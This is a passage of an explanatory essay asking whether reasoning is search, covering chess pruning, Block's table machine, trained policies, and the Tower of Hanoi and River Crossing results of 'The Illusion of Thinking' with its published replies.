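A commenter objects that good chess programs don't examine the full tree. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard method, drops a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than a move already found. Trying the best moves first lets the program drop most of the tree and, under ideal conditions, would reduce 10¹⁷ leaves to about 1.9 billion. That is still a lot, but a program that examined only checks after the rook sacrifice would have very little to search, because White has few legal replies to a check. The author replies that people find constraints specific to a problem that may be entirely new, whereas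 programmers build shortcuts such as "try checks first" into the program beforehand.

This describes a real difference in how the alternatives are narrowed down, but the author was still searching in the ordinary sense, although the search was very small. The author considered three rook moves, looked at what followed from them and chose one. Rejecting the rook move to d7, for example, required imagining it and seeing that White has a reply.

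### Search in another space

We can also describe reasoning with constraints as search in a different problem space. Each state is the set of moves that are still possible, and each step adds a constraint that removes some of them. The search starts with every legal move and aims to leave only one. The Lattice Deduction Transformer treats Sudoku similarly, by removing impossible digits from each cell.

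This description is useful because the new space can be far smaller than the old one. According to Russell and Norvig's AI textbook, which the post cites, programs designed for constraint problems can often solve problems orders of magnitude larger than general-purpose search can. Solving the problem then depends on finding good constraints, which may also require search.

But if any change of space is allowed, the claim that reasoning is search loses most of its content. Adding 47 and 38 on paper would count as a search through partly finished sums, with one possible step from each state. By that standard every computer program searches, including the one that halves and triples numbers. To rule out such cases, the definition of search must require that the system itself generate at least two alternatives and choose between them based on its evaluation of them.

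With that condition, some reasoning involves no search. If Ann is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Carl and Carl is taller than Dora, then Ann is taller than Dora. A program that always combines the first two facts on its list, and puts the result back at the top, reaches this conclusion in two steps without comparing anything. Boghossian's inference about the wet streets has no alternatives either. People often have to search among thousands of beliefs for the two that matter, but that is how they find their premises. They can still draw the conclusion when somebody gives them exactly the premises they need.

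So the converse claim is false unless "search" covers nearly all computation. Search is one way of working out consequences, and it is needed when a reasoner doesn't know in advance which step will help, as is usual in chess, proof and programming.

The definitions disagree about these cases as follows. A table that lists the right move for each of the 27 arrangements of the small Tower of Hanoi is included for comparison.

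| Case | Compares alternatives | Bottou | Lawrence and Maasch | Boghossian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Yes | Reasoning | Reasoning | Not reasoning |
| Person finding the checkmate | Yes, a few | Reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning |
| Person inferring that the streets are wet | No | Reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning |
| Table of 27 moves | No | Not reasoning, as no question is new | Arguably one-step reasoning | Not reasoning |

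### Block's table machine

The table of 27 moves is a small version of a machine that the philosopher Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to show that something can behave intelligently without being intelligent. He imagined programmers listing every conversation that people could type in an hour and keeping those in which one side always replies sensibly. The list is finite because people can type only so much in an hour. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next reply.

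The machine would give sensible replies for the whole hour, whatever anyone typed. But Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had already thought of every reply. He compares it to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

The machine seems impossible to build. Block roughly estimates 10¹⁵ sensible sentences and 100 sentences per hour, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He argues that this doesn't matter for a claim about what intelligence is. If an unintelligent machine could conceivably give sensible replies to everything, then intelligence can't simply be the capacity to do so.

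A further objection comes from Newell and Simon's view that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search. The definition could then require a system to respond sensibly without needing exponentially growing resources. Block points out that this already gives up the purely behavioural definition, since it restricts how the system works internally. He also finds the condition ambiguous, because it could mean postponing the explosion for long enough, which some version of his machine might manage, or avoiding it altogether, which people might fail to do.

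Another reply, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, is that the machine's linguistic behaviour shows that it isn't intelligent, so we don't need to appeal to what happens inside it.

Block's argument mostly helps those who define reasoning as search, because they too think that the process matters. But it also shows that they have to be careful with the word "search". Block describes his machine as searching its list, and calls one version a "tree-searcher". Looking up a stored reply may be a search, like looking up a name in a phone book, but it doesn't involve working out consequences. On the first premise of the argument, only a search that does so counts as reasoning.

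### Policies that have absorbed a search

If training stores the results of search in a policy, the finished policy might just be a version of Block's machine. For the Tower of Hanoi it can be, since a program can look up each move in a finished Q-learning table without working out any later moves.

A large network is different because it has to handle cases that were never stored. The chess network trained on Stockfish's evaluations has far fewer parameters than it had training examples, so it can't store a separate entry for each, and it also solves puzzles that weren't in its training data. It must therefore compute something for a new position, whether by recognising patterns or by looking ahead. The Sokoban network builds and revises routes internally, so it has learned a method of search as well as the results.

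Block's chess player who copies grandmasters suggests that it may matter whose results a network learned to reproduce. AlphaZero's policy reproduces the results of its own earlier searches, while the network trained on Stockfish's evaluations reproduces those of another program. AlphaZero's policy seems to deserve more credit for its moves, just as a mathematician deserves more credit for remembering her own proof than someone else's. But the networks differ here in where their training data came from, and both may do the same kind of computation when they pick a move.

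Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, argues that a stored belief keeps the basis on which the person first formed it, even after the person has forgotten that basis. In a long proof, one may rely on a line from ten pages earlier without repeating its derivation. Memory preserves the result, and the original reasoning still justifies it. Similarly, an earlier search might justify a trained policy's move even though the policy does no reasoning when it plays the move.

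The analogy works best for a position that the program has searched. In a new position, the policy's choice depends on weights shaped by millions of searches rather than on any single search. In Q-learning, there may have been no search at all.

This eases the tension between the claim that training stores the results of search and the claim that searching is reasoning. The reasoning happened during training, and the policy stores its results. The policy may or may not have also learned to do some of the reasoning itself.

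### Knowledge and reasoning

Psychologists similarly distinguish crystallised intelligence, which draws on what a person already knows, from fluid intelligence, the ability to think through something new. Knowing the multiplication tables is crystallised intelligence, while proving an unfamiliar theorem mostly requires fluid intelligence. For a program, one could measure the crystallised part by how well it does with very little computation, and the fluid part by how much it improves with more. AlphaZero's policy network reached a rating of 1,777 alone, which on this measure reflects its knowledge, and search added 693 points, which reflect its reasoning.

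By this measure, storing the results of search can make a program stronger while reducing how much it gains from reasoning. If further training raised the policy's rating to 2,300 and the full program's to 2,600, the program would be stronger with or without search, but the gain from search would shrink from 693 points to 300.

This measure is rough because it counts any look-ahead within a single pass through the network as knowledge and any gain from extra computation as reasoning, including the gain from sampling 100 answers and letting a checker pick the right one. A person who improves her answer by looking something up would also count as reasoning if one measured only the extra time.

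Nwadike and colleagues show how the same change affects tests of language models. A model that has seen three problems of a certain type may have to reason about the fourth. After 10,000, it may be able to complete a familiar pattern instead. They call this learned association "comprehension" and distinguish it from memorisation, which is reproducing a text almost exactly. So the same test can measure reasoning in one model and association in another. RLVR often trains a model on tens of thousands of mathematics problems, so it could raise a score while making the test a poorer measure of reasoning.

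Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, found a possible sign of this in mathematics competitions. People did better on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the 2025 exam was easier, but language models did worse. The models may have seen the older problems, or discussions of them, during training.

### The puzzles in The Illusion of Thinking

To avoid this difficulty, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple used puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. They tested reasoning models from early 2025 on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. They compared two of these models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, each with a counterpart that doesn't write out a long chain of thought.

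In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents have to cross a river in a boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat holds two people for puzzles with two or three pairs and three people for larger ones.

On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models were clearly better on medium-sized puzzles. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to about zero. As the puzzles grew, the reasoning models at first wrote longer chains of thought. Near the point where they began to fail, their chains became shorter, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

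With its thinking mode on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. Models began to fail at about eight disks, which takes 255 moves, and giving them the algorithm in the prompt didn't help. Yet Claude failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and made its first mistake after about four moves.

Shojaee and colleagues also used a simulator to check the solutions Claude tried in its chains of thought. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the right solution early and then went on to try wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it tried wrong solutions first and found the right one later. On the hardest, it found no correct solution and often stuck with an early wrong one. They conclude that such models fail to develop general problem-solving abilities beyond a certain complexity, though they acknowledge that puzzles are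 a narrow sample of reasoning.

### The replies

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argues that the failures come mainly from the design of the tests. According to the paper's contribution note, the language model Claude Opus did most of the writing. The paper's most damaging point is that River Crossing can't be solved with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, yet Shojaee and colleagues included such puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which analyses the same two puzzles, makes the same criticism. But the puzzle with three pairs can be solved, so this criticism doesn't explain why Claude failed there.

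Lawsen's other main objection is that the models had to write out every move. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not for 13. The 15-disk solution has 32,767 moves and would take about 330,000 tokens. In a small number of trials, Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that prints this solution, and they nearly always got it right, in under 5,000 tokens.

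The output limit can't explain the failures at eight disks, because 255 moves take only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that models fail well before the limit, and suggests that they stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Stopping early may explain some failures, but not those in which the model writes a wrong move.

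Small errors can explain many of those failures. If a model writes each move correctly 99% of the time, it completes 31 moves in about 73% of attempts, 255 moves in about 8%, and 1,023 moves (ten disks) almost never. Accuracy would collapse as the puzzle grew, even though the model was no worse at any single move. At the same error rate, it would complete 11 moves about 90% of the time, so River Crossing needs another explanation.

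Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had little to recall because the web contains few examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs. Another possibility is that River Crossing requires search, since a legal move can lead to a dead end. A player who knows the rule for the Tower of Hanoi never has to choose between moves. Still, a simple program could search either puzzle almost instantly. River Crossing with three pairs has at most 128 states, because six people and a boat can each be on one of two banks, and the eight-disk tower has 6,561.

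The two sides seem to agree that the models knew the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, which appears in many programming textbooks. That would explain why adding it to the prompt made no difference. A model that writes the program may therefore only be recalling it. The two sides disagree about whether failing to carry out a known procedure is a failure to reason.

Whether a model is a reasoner depends on the definition of reasoning. For Lawrence and Maasch, reasoning means applying rules exactly, so a model that writes an illegal move has made an invalid step. If reasoning is search, then following the known rule for the tower isn't reasoning, and the River Crossing results are much more relevant. On Bottou's definition, a better test would be a new puzzle that requires the model to combine methods it knows from elsewhere.

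None of this supports a general verdict on language models. The experiments tested a few models from early 2025, and the puzzle sizes at which they failed are weak evidence about newer ones. Even for those models, "can't reason" is too strong. On medium-sized puzzles, Claude tried and rejected solutions before reaching a correct one, which is a search if the chain of thought is a fair record of how it got there.

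### What counts as evidence

People who argue about whether a model reasons often disagree about the evidence as well as the definition. On a behavioural criterion, a system reasons if it solves a wide enough range of new problems, while a process criterion also requires it to get its answers in the right way. The survey *Beyond Accuracy* (2024) uses "behaviour" differently. It contrasts reasoning "performance", which is about results, with reasoning "behaviour", which includes the underlying mechanisms and so falls under the process criterion.

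| Observation | Behavioural criterion | Process criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to problems like those in training | Weak evidence | Hardly any evidence |
| Right answers to random new problems, too many to store | Strong evidence | Rules out a table, but not a shortcut |
| Better answers with more thinking time | Further evidence | Suggestive |
| A written argument in which every step follows | Strong evidence | Counts only if the answer depends on it |
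| Changing an intermediate result changes the answer to match | Not required | Strong evidence |

Block's machine shows that no amount of good behaviour guarantees the right process, but in practice behaviour can reveal a lot about process. If a program had stored the answers to one in a million possible problems and a tester chose problems at random, the chance that it had stored the answers to both of the first two would be one in a trillion. A handful of correct answers, on problems where guessing doesn't work, would be enough to show that it isn't using a table. A proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before is even better evidence, because there was no complete proof to recall.

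Behaviour is less useful for telling search from a good shortcut. A program that plays the Tower of Hanoi perfectly with any number of disks may be searching or following the two-line rule. Researchers can sometimes tell which by testing the program on problems where the shortcut fails. Otherwise they have to look inside the program, as they did with the Sokoban network.

For language models, Nwadike and colleagues propose using the written chain of thought as the main evidence of reasoning. They argue that researchers should check whether it is valid and whether it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached the answer. The chain of thought has the advantages that anyone can read it and that, on a long enough problem, the model has to use it for some of the computation, because a single pass through a transformer has a fixed depth.

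On short problems, a model's answer may not depend on the steps it writes. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 by writing that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the total is 408. A researcher can change the 68 to 78 and let the model continue. If it now answers 418, it is using what it has written. If it still answers 408, it may have got the answer in some other way, without using the written steps. Or it may have detected and corrected the error, which would be a sign of reasoning by almost any definition.
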